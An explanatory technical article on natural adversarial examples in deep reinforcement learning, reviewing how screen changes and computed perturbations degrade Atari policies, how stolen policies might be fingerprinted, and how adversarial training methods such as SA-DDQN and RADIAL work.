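# Natural adversarial examples in deep reinforcement learning: how environment changes break policies, and whether they can identify them

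## Policies, perturbations and stolen copies

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions, such as the moves in a video game or the motor commands of a robot, by rewarding it for good results. The trained network is called a policy, and it chooses an action based on what the agent observes. Policies can reach a superhuman standard and still fail when their surroundings change a little, such as when the picture is slightly tilted or an opponent plays oddly. Changes that cause failures like these, though nobody designed them by studying the network, are called natural adversarial examples. They matter for safety because robots and vehicles meet conditions that their training didn't include. They may also matter for ownership, because policies that different people train for the same task may fail in different ways, so a policy's failures might show where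 it came from.

### An agent playing Pong

Much of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Pong, one of the simplest, is a version of table tennis in which each side slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent is the program that controls one paddle, and everything else, including the opponent, is its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen), chooses an action (up, down or stay) and receives a reward of +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete game, which ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the total reward ranges from −21 to +21.

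At DeepMind, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set the pattern for this work in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They shrank each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 greyscale image. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network received the last four frames together. It was not told the rules or which pixels showed the ball. Using one network design for seven games, they beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. Each game still needed its own training run. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one game could not play another well.

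The mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode. In Pong, the true state is in the console's memory, and the policy receives only pictures of it. Papers on Atari often ignore this difference and call the stacked frames the state, but it matters here because a fault in the picture doesn't change the game itself.

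The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues is a value-based method. For every available action it outputs a Q-value, an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and training uses each recorded step of play to push the network towards that equality. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random so that it tries actions it does not yet rate highly. The trained policy is deterministic, so the same four frames always produce the same action. When the two highest Q-values are close, a tiny change in the frames can reverse their order and change the action.

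Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that adjusts the choice of action directly. In a game like Pong, the network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. After a batch of play, training calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because a single batch can change the policy too much, PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to move their ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with this band averaged 0.82. Without any limit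 on the update, the average was −0.39.

Both methods involve chance, because the network starts from random weights and the agent's early actions determine which situations it learns from later. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that policies trained for the same task could therefore differ considerably, even in the features they extract from the screen. Telling a copied policy from an independent one depends on such differences.

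### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a direction chosen to do the most harm, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Researchers usually measure the alteration with a norm and require it to be no greater than a bound, ε. Under the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, each pixel can change by at most 1% of the full range. Other norms limit the total change instead. The ℓ1 norm, for example, adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the alteration in a few pixels.

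Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap way of finding such an input, the fast gradient method. In its maximum-norm form it is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original input, θ the network's weights, y the correct answer, and J the loss that training tries to minimize. The gradient of J with respect to x shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

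Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of such small steps as the sum of many small contributions. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by ε times m times n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs. An Atari policy of the kind described above has 84 × 84 × 4 inputs, or 28,224. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions tend to cancel. Natural changes such as a blur or a tilt move many pixels in a coordinated way, so a policy may be vulnerable to them as well as to deliberately computed alterations.

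A game frame has no correct answer to use as y in the formula, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's own preferred action, assuming that a well-trained policy usually chooses well. They attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. In many cases, perturbations with a maximum norm of at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more, even though the altered frames became identical to the originals when stored as ordinary 8-bit images. In one Pong frame, the best attack under the ℓ1 norm painted a fake ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point. Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed other policies trained for the same game, but they were less effective, especially when the training algorithm differed.

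### Natural changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, lists what an attacker needs for attacks of this sort: access to the policy's perception system, knowledge of how its owner trained it, and the ability to alter observations in real time. A natural change requires none of these. It is a change of image, scene, rules or opponent that could occur without anyone computing it against the policy's network. A natural adversarial example is a situation produced by such a change in which the policy acts badly. Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use, including the many that do no harm.

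"Natural" describes the situation, regardless of anyone's motive for creating it. A researcher may tilt the screen on purpose, but a loose camera mount could produce the same tilt. An opponent may search for moves that confuse a particular policy, but if the moves are legal, the resulting positions are still natural because a player who knew nothing about the policy could have made the same moves.

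The phrase came into computer vision with a narrower meaning. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected real, unmodified photographs and kept those that a standard image classifier got wrong. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only the classifier's failures left 8,925, a filter for variety reduced these to 1,452, and people picked 80 clear ones by hand. A classifier not used in the selection got about 2% of the final 7,500 images right, compared with an estimated 90% for people. These images are adversarial because of how they were selected, whereas a policy usually faces a change to a running environment, and the harm appears over an episode instead of in one wrong label. Hendrycks and colleagues also valued their images for fooling many models at once, but identifying a single policy requires failures that other models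 do not share.

A task can change in four ways. A change to the image, such as blur, a one-pixel shift or a different brightness, alters what the policy receives but not the game itself. A change to the layout puts familiar objects in unfamiliar positions, such as a stove on the other side of the kitchen. A change to the rules or dynamics alters what actions do. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), for instance, raises gravity to 110% of normal or pushes an agent's torso with a force of 5 or 10 newtons. The fourth kind of change comes from other agents. An opponent is part of the policy's environment, so a new opponent amounts to new dynamics, though an opponent can also adapt to the policy's weaknesses. Technical surveys often classify changes differently. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies disturbances by whether they affect observations,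 dynamics, actions or rewards, so layout and opponents have no categories of their own.

How to interpret a failure depends on whether the change affects what the policy observes or the dynamics of the environment. If only the image is blurred, the best action stays the same, so a policy that now chooses a losing action has made a mistake because of the blur. If gravity increases, the best action may change, and a policy can fail by doing exactly what it did before. Poor results after a change in dynamics are therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in perception, and may only mean that the task has changed.

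Small error rates also do more harm in a sequence of decisions than in separate ones. A classifier with a 1% error rate still gets 99 out of 100 images right. But if each of an agent's actions independently has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, the agent's chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a change in the surroundings raises the error rate to 3%, the chance of survival falls to about 5%, though the same increase would barely show in a classifier's test score. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a 60-frame-per-second game takes 100 steps in under seven seconds.

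Real tasks can be more or less forgiving than this sum implies. In Pong, a missed ball loses only one point and play restarts. But mistakes are seldom independent, because a wrong move can carry the agent into positions it rarely met in training, where further mistakes are more likely. The appendix to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also contrasts reinforcement learning, where the effects of perturbations compound along the agent's path, with supervised learning, where no input depends on the model's previous answer.

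### Proving that a policy is a copy

Good policies are expensive to train but easy to copy. A thief may steal the network itself through a hardware or software weakness, or may only need to watch the policy act. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, reproduced policies closely by training imitations on their observed behaviour. Attorneys in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that intellectual-property protection for AI is relatively scarce and that companies now turn to trade-secret litigation. A plaintiff in such a case would want evidence linking the rival's product to the original. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, mention non-financial reasons to identify a policy. A regulator may want to check that a vehicle runs certified software, and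 investigators may need to know which policy was in control when a robot caused an accident.

Comparing files rarely shows whether a policy was stolen. In the setting of *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023), the thief fine-tunes the stolen network (trains it a little further) or prunes it (deletes its weakest connections), then sells the result without revealing the weights. An independent judge can give the suspect policy observations and record its actions, but cannot look inside. The judge has to recognise such altered copies and also clear independent policies, which somebody else trained honestly for the same task. Skill alone is poor evidence of copying, because every competent Pong policy returns the ball, but an unusual mistake that both policies make is stronger evidence.

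An owner can identify a policy by a fingerprint or a watermark. A fingerprint is a reaction the policy already has, which the owner finds without changing its training. A watermark is a signal the owner adds on purpose. For example, Amir and colleagues replace the random variation in a robot's movements with variation generated from a secret key, which someone with the key can later detect in video of the robot. The owner controls a watermark but has to add it before releasing the policy. *CSF* (2026), a paper on image generators, lists as a drawback that watermarking cannot help with models already deployed without one. An owner can still find a fingerprint for a policy that has already been deployed, provided it has a distinctive enough reaction.

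Researchers use the terms "fingerprinting" and "watermarking" loosely. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) criticizes the frequent use of "fingerprinting" for secret triggers that an owner has deliberately trained into a model, which are watermarks by the definition above. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which covers policies that control robots from camera images and instructions, uses both words for the same added signal.

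"Evasion" is even more confusing, because Tekgul and Asokan use it for two unrelated activities. An evasion attack targets someone else's policy while it runs, and succeeds when the policy chooses wrong actions. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built one from a single perturbation computed in advance. Adding it to a frame took about 0.027 milliseconds, far less than the interval between frames, and it could wipe out an agent's entire score. The other activity is evading verification, in which a thief tries to keep a stolen policy from being recognised, perhaps by mixing in random actions or retraining it. The thief needs the policy to keep scoring well, because a copy that plays badly is worth little, whereas an evasion attack is meant to make the score collapse.

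FLARE identifies a policy by its reactions to a fixed image mask, which the owner computes from the policy's network. At the end of the paper, Tekgul and Asokan suggested looking for a less artificial fingerprint. Policies are known to lose robustness in altered environments, and they reasoned that an owner might use this weakness to identify a policy. The reaction would have to be non-transferable, meaning that the policy and its derived copies share it but independent policies do not. For example, a change that makes every Pong policy fail in the same way could not identify any of them. They left for future work the question of whether a deliberate change of environment can single out one policy and its copies.

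## Atari agents and small changes to the screen

Natural changes can help identify a trained policy only if they disturb its behavior. Korkmaz (2023) provides direct evidence that they do. Korkmaz altered the screens of five Atari games in six simple ways, such as tilting the picture or shifting it by a pixel, and compared the resulting loss of points with the loss from a perturbation computed against the policy's own network. Most of the simple changes lowered the score at least as much as the computed perturbation did, and most also altered the picture less by one measure of visual similarity.

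The agents learned their policies with Double DQN, a version of the deep Q-network that overestimates Q-values less. Besides Pong, they played BankHeist, in which the player drives through a maze robbing banks; JamesBond, in which a vehicle has to jump over obstacles; and two flying and shooting games, Riverraid and TimePilot.

### Two definitions of a sensitive direction

Korkmaz treats every alteration as something added to a frame. If s is the original frame and s + ξ the blurred one, then ξ is the difference between them. It varies from frame to frame, because blur affects each picture differently. An alteration ξ is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy π if it meets two conditions:

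$$P\big(s,\; s+\xi(s,\pi)\big)\le\epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G_{\text{altered}}\right] < \delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_{\text{original}}\right], \qquad G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

In the first condition, P measures how different two frames look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The second condition compares two expected values of the return G, which is the sum of the rewards r over the T steps of an episode, discounted by γ. The policy chooses its actions from the altered frames s + ξ(s, π) on the left and from the original frames on the right. If δ is 0.5 and the normal expected return is positive, the alteration must reduce it by more than half. On both sides, the rewards and the next state depend on the true state, so the alteration changes what the policy sees but not the rules of the game.

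An alteration written as ξ(s, π) may depend on the policy, including its weights. Korkmaz's second definition is of a fixed high-sensitivity direction, which is a function ξ(s) of the frame alone and must meet both conditions for every policy in some set Π. Korkmaz also calls such directions policy-independent.

A direction that harms every policy in a set reveals a weakness they share, so it is of little use for identifying any one of them. The policies might still differ in which wrong actions they take, but the definition is based only on reward. The experiment is also only a limited test of whether a direction harms every policy, since the main results concern policies from a single training algorithm.

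The definition uses reward because a game frame has no correct answer, so a perturbation that changes the policy's action might do no harm, as Korkmaz (2021) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. Korkmaz also required that random noise of the same size have almost no effect on the return, a condition the 2023 definition leaves out. Without this control, it is hard to tell whether a policy is sensitive to tilting in particular or would fail under any disturbance of that size.

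### Measuring how different two frames look

For P, Korkmaz used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Pixel-by-pixel differences are a poor guide to what people notice. Blur, for example, can look obvious while changing each pixel only a little. LPIPS instead compares the features that an image-recognition network, separate from the policy under test, computes from each picture.

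Both frames pass through this network, which produces a grid of numbers at each of several layers. Every position in the grid has one number per channel, where a channel responds to some feature such as an edge or a texture. The calculation rescales the numbers at each position so that, taken together as a vector, they have length 1. It then subtracts one frame's numbers from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a fixed weight, squares the results and adds them up. Finally it averages over all positions in a layer and sums over the layers:

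$$P(s,\hat s)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{s,hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{\hat s,hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here ŷ stands for the rescaled numbers, H and W for the height and width of the grid at layer l, and w for the channel weights. Identical frames have a distance of 0.

The weights can come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Before any adjustment of the weights, three standard recognition networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance. LPIPS is therefore better than pixel distance at matching human judgements of photographs, but photographs look little like the flat shapes of an Atari screen.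 LPIPS also has no natural threshold for what people notice, so a distance of 0.05 does not mean that a player would miss the change.

Averaging over positions can also hide small changes that matter in a game. The Pong ball takes up very little of the screen, so erasing it would barely raise the average, even though the game would be unplayable without it.

### Six changes to the screen

Korkmaz kept the six natural changes as simple as possible. The brightness and contrast change multiplies each pixel value by α and adds β. Blurring replaces each pixel with the median of a small square around it. Rotation turns the frame about its centre, and shifting moves it by one or two pixels. A perspective change stretches the frame as if the viewer had moved slightly to one side, and Korkmaz measured it by the furthest distance any corner moves. Compression adds the blocky edges and faint ripples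 that appear when an image format discards fine detail. The paper's main table lists no setting for compression. The other settings were as follows.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast: multiply by α | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Brightness: then add β | +40 | +20 | +40 | −275 | −260 |
| Blur window (pixels) | 5 × 5 | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 |
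| Rotation | 1.4° | 1.6° | 3° | 1.8° | 5° |
| Shift across, down (pixels) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Perspective, largest corner movement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Some of these changes are slight. Rotating an 84-pixel-wide frame by 1.4° moves the middle of each edge by about one pixel. In JamesBond, the brightness change turns black pixels very dark grey, from 0 to 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and barely changes white ones.

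Other changes are drastic. Multiplying by 2.4 and subtracting 275, as in Riverraid, pushes every pixel darker than 115 to zero or below and every pixel brighter than 220 past the maximum. If the program then cuts the values off at 0 and 255, dark objects on a dark background merge into solid black. Median blur with a 3 × 3 window also removes any object that never fills at least five of the nine pixels, so a ball one or two pixels across would vanish. No policy could play well from frames without the ball, so failing on them doesn't show that a policy is oversensitive.

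### The computed attack

For comparison, Korkmaz used a method that Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The fast gradient method takes one step of a fixed size, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest step that changes the network's decision. Adapted to a policy with Q-values, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat s}\;\lVert \hat s-s\rVert_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^*(\hat s)\neq a^*(s)$$

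where ŝ is the altered frame and a*(s) is the policy's preferred action on frame s, the one with the highest Q-value. The search also keeps ŝ within a set distance of s.

The constraint is hard to handle directly, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty that shrinks as the network approaches the wrong decision. They then used gradient descent to minimize the size of the change plus c times this penalty, adjusting c to find a small change that still worked. In one set of tests on image classifiers, they tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 descent steps for each value. The new attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as a stronger benchmark than the fast gradient method, though it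 requires more computation.

Carlini and Wagner assume the attacker has complete access to the network, because their search follows its gradients. To attack a policy during play, the attacker must also intercept each frame, compute a new change for it and pass on the altered frame before the policy acts. An attacker who instead tilts the picture can keep the same tilt for the whole game, and needs only a way to alter the picture and some idea of how far to tilt it.

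In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one randomly chosen frame and added it unchanged to every frame of another episode. The perturbation doesn't have to be computed during play, but computing it still requires a trained network.

### Points lost in five games

Game scores have different scales, so Korkmaz converted each loss into an impact:

$$I=\frac{C-A}{C-M}$$

C is the policy's normal, or clean, score, A is its score on altered frames, and M is a fixed minimum score for the game. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score has dropped to the minimum. In Pong, a policy that normally wins 21–0 has a clean score of 21. The computed attack lowered the average to −20.8, and the minimum is −21, so the impact is (21 + 20.8) / (21 + 21) = 41.8 / 42, or 0.995.

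The table below gives the average impact over ten runs, with the LPIPS distance from the original frames in brackets.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.995 (0.613) | 0.928 (0.271) | 0.567 (0.134) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 (0.031) | 0.913 (0.011) | 1.000 (0.219) | 0.951 (0.215) | 0.663 (0.105) |
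| Blur | 0.979 (0.167) | 0.635 (0.071) | 1.000 (0.035) | 0.946 (0.144) | 0.589 (0.201) |
| Rotation | 0.997 (0.052) | 0.635 (0.028) | 0.990 (0.102) | 0.942 (0.042) | 0.581 (0.102) |
| Shift | 0.985 (0.049) | 0.865 (0.065) | 1.000 (0.246) | 0.935 (0.095) | 0.623 (0.117) |
| Compression | 0.980 (0.024) | 0.884 (0.133) | 0.962 (0.251) | 0.803 (0.225) | 0.578 (0.159) |
| Perspective | 0.998 (0.040) | 0.865 (0.012) | 0.996 (0.014) | 0.968 (0.042) | 0.624 (0.044) |

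Every natural change lowered the policy's score by more than half of the possible total, and in 24 of the 30 cases it did more damage than the computed attack. Many of those differences are too small to matter. In Pong and BankHeist, almost every method destroys the policy's play, so no method can do much more damage than another. In TimePilot, the standard errors, which range from 0.15 to 0.27, are larger than the gap between the highest and lowest impacts.

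The difference between the computed attack and the brightness change is clearest in JamesBond, where the attack had an impact of 0.451 and the brightness change had an impact of 0.913. The policy averaged 285 points under the attack and 45 under the brightness change. These figures imply a normal score of about 520, if the minimum is 0. If δ is 0.5, the brightness change would count as a high-sensitivity direction and the attack would not. However, this comparison uses final scores, while the definition discounts later rewards.

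A few of the printed figures are inconsistent. In TimePilot, the policy scored 3,150 points under rotation and 3,180 under the brightness change, so rotation should have the slightly higher impact, but the paper lists 0.581 for rotation and 0.663 for brightness. In Riverraid, the listed impact of compression is 0.803, but it should be about 0.830 to match the other scores in that column, which suggests that two digits were swapped. Correcting either figure would not change which method did more damage.

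A simple brightness change can lower the score more than an attack designed with full knowledge of the network, partly because the attack searches for the smallest change that makes the policy prefer a different action, not the change that lowers the score most. The new action may be nearly as good as the old one. The comparison therefore shows that natural changes can be worse than this attack, but not that they are worse than the worst possible perturbation.

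In JamesBond, recomputing the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for every frame had an impact of only 0.038, about the same as random noise. Korkmaz also tried a variant that concentrates the change in fewer pixels, and a single perturbation of this kind, taken from one frame and added to all the others, had an impact of 0.612. The 2021 paper suggests a more specific reason for this gap, which is that the fixed perturbation kept pushing the policy towards the same action and so stopped the vehicle from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. Perturbations recomputed for each frame pushed the policy towards a different action each time, and the errors did less harm.

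A brightness change is also the same on every frame, so it could work in a similar way. This is a conjecture, because the 2023 results include scores but not the agents' actions. Being the same on every frame also isn't enough to make a perturbation do much harm. When Korkmaz used the ordinary Carlini–Wagner method to compute the fixed perturbation, its impact in JamesBond was only 0.019.

### Are the natural changes harder to see?

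Korkmaz describes the natural changes as visually imperceptible and closer to the original frames than the computed perturbations are. Measured by LPIPS distance, the second claim holds in 27 of the 30 cases. The perspective change supports this claim best. It had a higher impact and a smaller distance than the attack in all five games, and in Pong its distance was 0.014, compared with 0.613 for the attack. Shifting also had a higher impact and a smaller distance than the attack in every game.

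The exceptions are blur in BankHeist, at 0.167 against 0.066 for the attack, and blur and compression in TimePilot. Zhang and colleagues noticed that deep networks are especially sensitive to blur compared with an older similarity measure, so it is unsurprising that two of the three exceptions are blur.

A change with a low LPIPS distance can still be visible. In an earlier workshop version of the work, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, Korkmaz claimed more cautiously that people would fail to recognize some of the changes. This is plausible for the JamesBond brightness change, which has a distance of 0.011, but much less so for the Riverraid one, which would turn much of the picture black.

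The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the computed attack, which minimizes pixel distance rather than LPIPS. An attack that minimized LPIPS might find perturbations that score far better on it. Carlini and Wagner warned that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they took no position on which was best.

The attack's settings also affect the result. Carlini and Wagner included a confidence parameter, κ, which sets how strongly the network must prefer the wrong answer. A higher value generally requires a larger change. They set κ to 0 for their own attacks, while Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 10. The main table of the 2023 paper gives no value for κ. A distance of 0.613 in Pong is very large for a method that looks for the smallest change, and a different setting might have reduced it.

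This weakens the claim that natural changes are generally less visible than computed ones, since that depends on how the perturbation is computed and how the difference is measured. It doesn't affect the finding that a one-pixel shift can ruin a policy.

### Chosen settings and unfamiliar screens

The settings in the experiment differ from game to game. A rotation of 1.4° was enough in BankHeist, whereas the TimePilot result uses 5°. The second definition does not let a designer use any information about the policy, and the transformations themselves use none. But anyone who tries several angles and keeps the most harmful one has learned something from the policy's behaviour, even without seeing its weights. An attacker with only one attempt would have to guess the angle.

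Korkmaz also varied the strength of some changes. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 hardly affected a standard policy but caused adversarially trained policies to collapse. On a summary page, Korkmaz highlights the claim that standard reinforcement learning is robust to imperceptible natural perturbations. That claim fits the results for mild brightness changes, but it is hard to reconcile with a table in which every natural change removes more than half of the possible score.

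Training did not prepare the policies for any of these changes. The Atari emulator draws the same scene with the same pixels every time, and the policies were trained only on those pictures. A policy can therefore rely on a wall or a paddle being at an exact position without being penalized in training. In the workshop paper, Korkmaz acknowledged that generalization is not the main concern in Atari and pointed to a set of more varied games as a harder test. The results show that ordinary training on one unchanging screen produces fragile policies, but they provide little evidence about policies trained on tilted and shifted screens.

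Each change alters the image the policy receives but leaves the game unchanged, although Korkmaz calls the changes innate to the environment. Shifting the image is a reasonable way to simulate a slipped camera, but a less convincing way to simulate a new room or a rearranged maze, where the objects have moved.

A filter can alter a recorded set of frames identically for each policy, so any difference in their actions comes from the policies alone. After a change to the game itself, two policies soon reach different situations, which makes their actions harder to compare.

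### The frequency analysis

Korkmaz also looked for a property that separates the natural changes from the computed attack, using Fourier analysis. This method describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual variations in brightness, and high frequencies are fine details and sharp edges. For an altered frame ŝ with I rows and J columns, the strength of the pattern with u waves down the frame and v waves across it is the absolute value of

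$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{x=0}^{I-1}\sum_{y=0}^{J-1}\hat s(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(ux/I+vy/J)}$$

where i is the square root of −1. Adding up the squared strengths of all patterns whose larger frequency is f gives the total energy at that frequency:

$$E(f)=\sum_{\max\{u,v\}=f}\lvert F(u,v)\rvert^2$$

In Riverraid, the computed attack added high-frequency energy, while compression removed it. The brightness and perspective changes reduced low-frequency energy. Korkmaz concluded that natural changes cover a broader part of the spectrum, so testing a policy only on computed perturbations gives too narrow a picture of its robustness.

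The paper also uses the analysis to explain why adversarial training might fail against natural changes: a policy that has learned to resist high-frequency disturbances may remain vulnerable to others. This is consistent with a 2021 finding, noted by Korkmaz in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that perturbations computed against adversarially trained policies are concentrated at lower frequencies.

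The account explains less about standard policies, which also fail although nobody trained them to resist any part of the spectrum. Energy also doesn't depend on where things are in the picture. If a picture moves one pixel to the right and the column that falls off the edge reappears on the left, the energy at every frequency stays the same. The edges may have behaved differently in the experiment, but the interior of the frame only changed position. Shifts of one or two pixels still had an impact of at least 0.935 in three of the five games, which energy alone can't explain.

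The Riverraid pattern may not apply to other games either. Adding β changes only the average brightness, which is the lowest frequency, while multiplying by α strengthens every pattern equally. In Riverraid β is −275, so low-frequency energy should fall. In BankHeist both settings brighten the picture, so low-frequency energy should rise. The brightness change still ruined the policy in both games.

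Korkmaz's spectra describe the altered pictures, not the policy's response to them, so they cannot separate the effect of a disturbance's frequency from the effects of its size and position. A researcher could test whether frequency matters by adding disturbances of equal size in different frequency bands and recording the score for each.

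## Does adversarial training protect against natural changes?

A slight change to the screen can ruin a policy's performance. Adversarial training tries to prevent this for small worst-case perturbations by penalizing a policy whenever one of them could change its action. It works well against the perturbations it is designed for, but Korkmaz argues that it makes policies more fragile to natural changes than ordinary training does. The evidence is too weak to support that claim fully, and the results of an independent 2025 test mostly suggest the opposite.

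### SA-DDQN and RADIAL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to the usual Markov decision process. Before the agent sees a state s, the adversary replaces it with some ŝ from a permitted set B(s), but the game continues from s. In their Atari experiments, B(s) contains every frame in which each pixel differs from the original by at most one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

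Earlier researchers had attacked the agent during training and hoped it would adapt. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried this in Pong, attacking half the frames, the agent's normal score was only 10.1 and it still lost 21–0 under attack. Their own method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each frame, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

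where a*(s) is the action the policy prefers on the unaltered frame and c is a small positive constant. The inner part finds the permitted frame in which a rival action comes closest to beating a*(s), or beats it by the most. Training pushes this number down until a*(s) leads by at least c in every permitted frame, and then the penalty stops changing. The method is called SA-DQN, for "state-adversarial", or SA-DDQN when the underlying algorithm is Double DQN.

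Because nobody can check every permitted frame, one version of SA-DQN uses gradients to search for a bad one, and another calculates an upper limit on how bad any permitted frame can be. Both versions kept a perfect score in Pong under attack, but only the second provided a proof that the policy's actions would not change.

RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, uses a less computationally demanding method called interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel with an interval, so a brightness of 100 becomes 99 to 101. Each unit of the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at the bottom of their intervals and inputs with negative weights are at the top, and it is highest in the opposite case. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval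 for each Q-value that is guaranteed to contain the true value for every permitted frame. The intervals are often wider than necessary, because the calculation assumes every input can take its worst value at once, even if no single frame could produce that combination.

RADIAL then penalizes overlap between the interval of the chosen action a and that of each alternative y:

$$\sum_y D_y\cdot\max\left(0,\;\overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12 D_y\right),\qquad D_y=\max\left(0,\,Q(a)-Q(y)\right)$$

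The bars above and below Q mark the top and bottom of an interval, and D is how much worse the alternative is on the unaltered frame. Suppose a Pong policy gives "up" a Q-value of 2.0, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.6, and "down" a Q-value of 1.0, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.6. The intervals overlap between 1.4 and 1.6, so some permitted frame might give "down" the higher Q-value. D is 1.0, and the penalty is 1.0 × (1.6 − 1.4 + 0.5) = 0.7. If training narrows the intervals to 1.8–2.2 and 0.8–1.2, the sum in brackets becomes −0.1 and the penalty falls to zero.

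The weight D keeps the penalty small when the policy might confuse actions of nearly equal value. If "down" had a value of 1.9 and an interval from 1.3 to 2.5, the overlap would be much larger, but the penalty would be only about 0.12. SA-DDQN has no such weight, but both methods assume that the policy's currently preferred action is correct. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) criticizes RADIAL for this assumption because the penalty can entrench a poor choice.

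Adversarial training helps a lot against computed perturbations of 1/255. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, these perturbations cut a standard policy's score on BankHeist from 1,325.5 to 29.5. Under attack, SA-DQN scored 1,237 and RADIAL scored 1,349.5, which was also RADIAL's score without an attack.

### What a certificate guarantees

When the interval for "up" lies entirely above the interval for "down", the calculation certifies that no permitted change to that frame can alter the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues certified 100% of their policy's actions in Pong, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, a chase game.

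A certificate covers only the frames it was calculated for. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" because the method guarantees nothing about unseen data. A certificate also guarantees only that the action stays the same, even if that action is bad, so a policy that always moved up would lose every game but have a certification rate of 100%.

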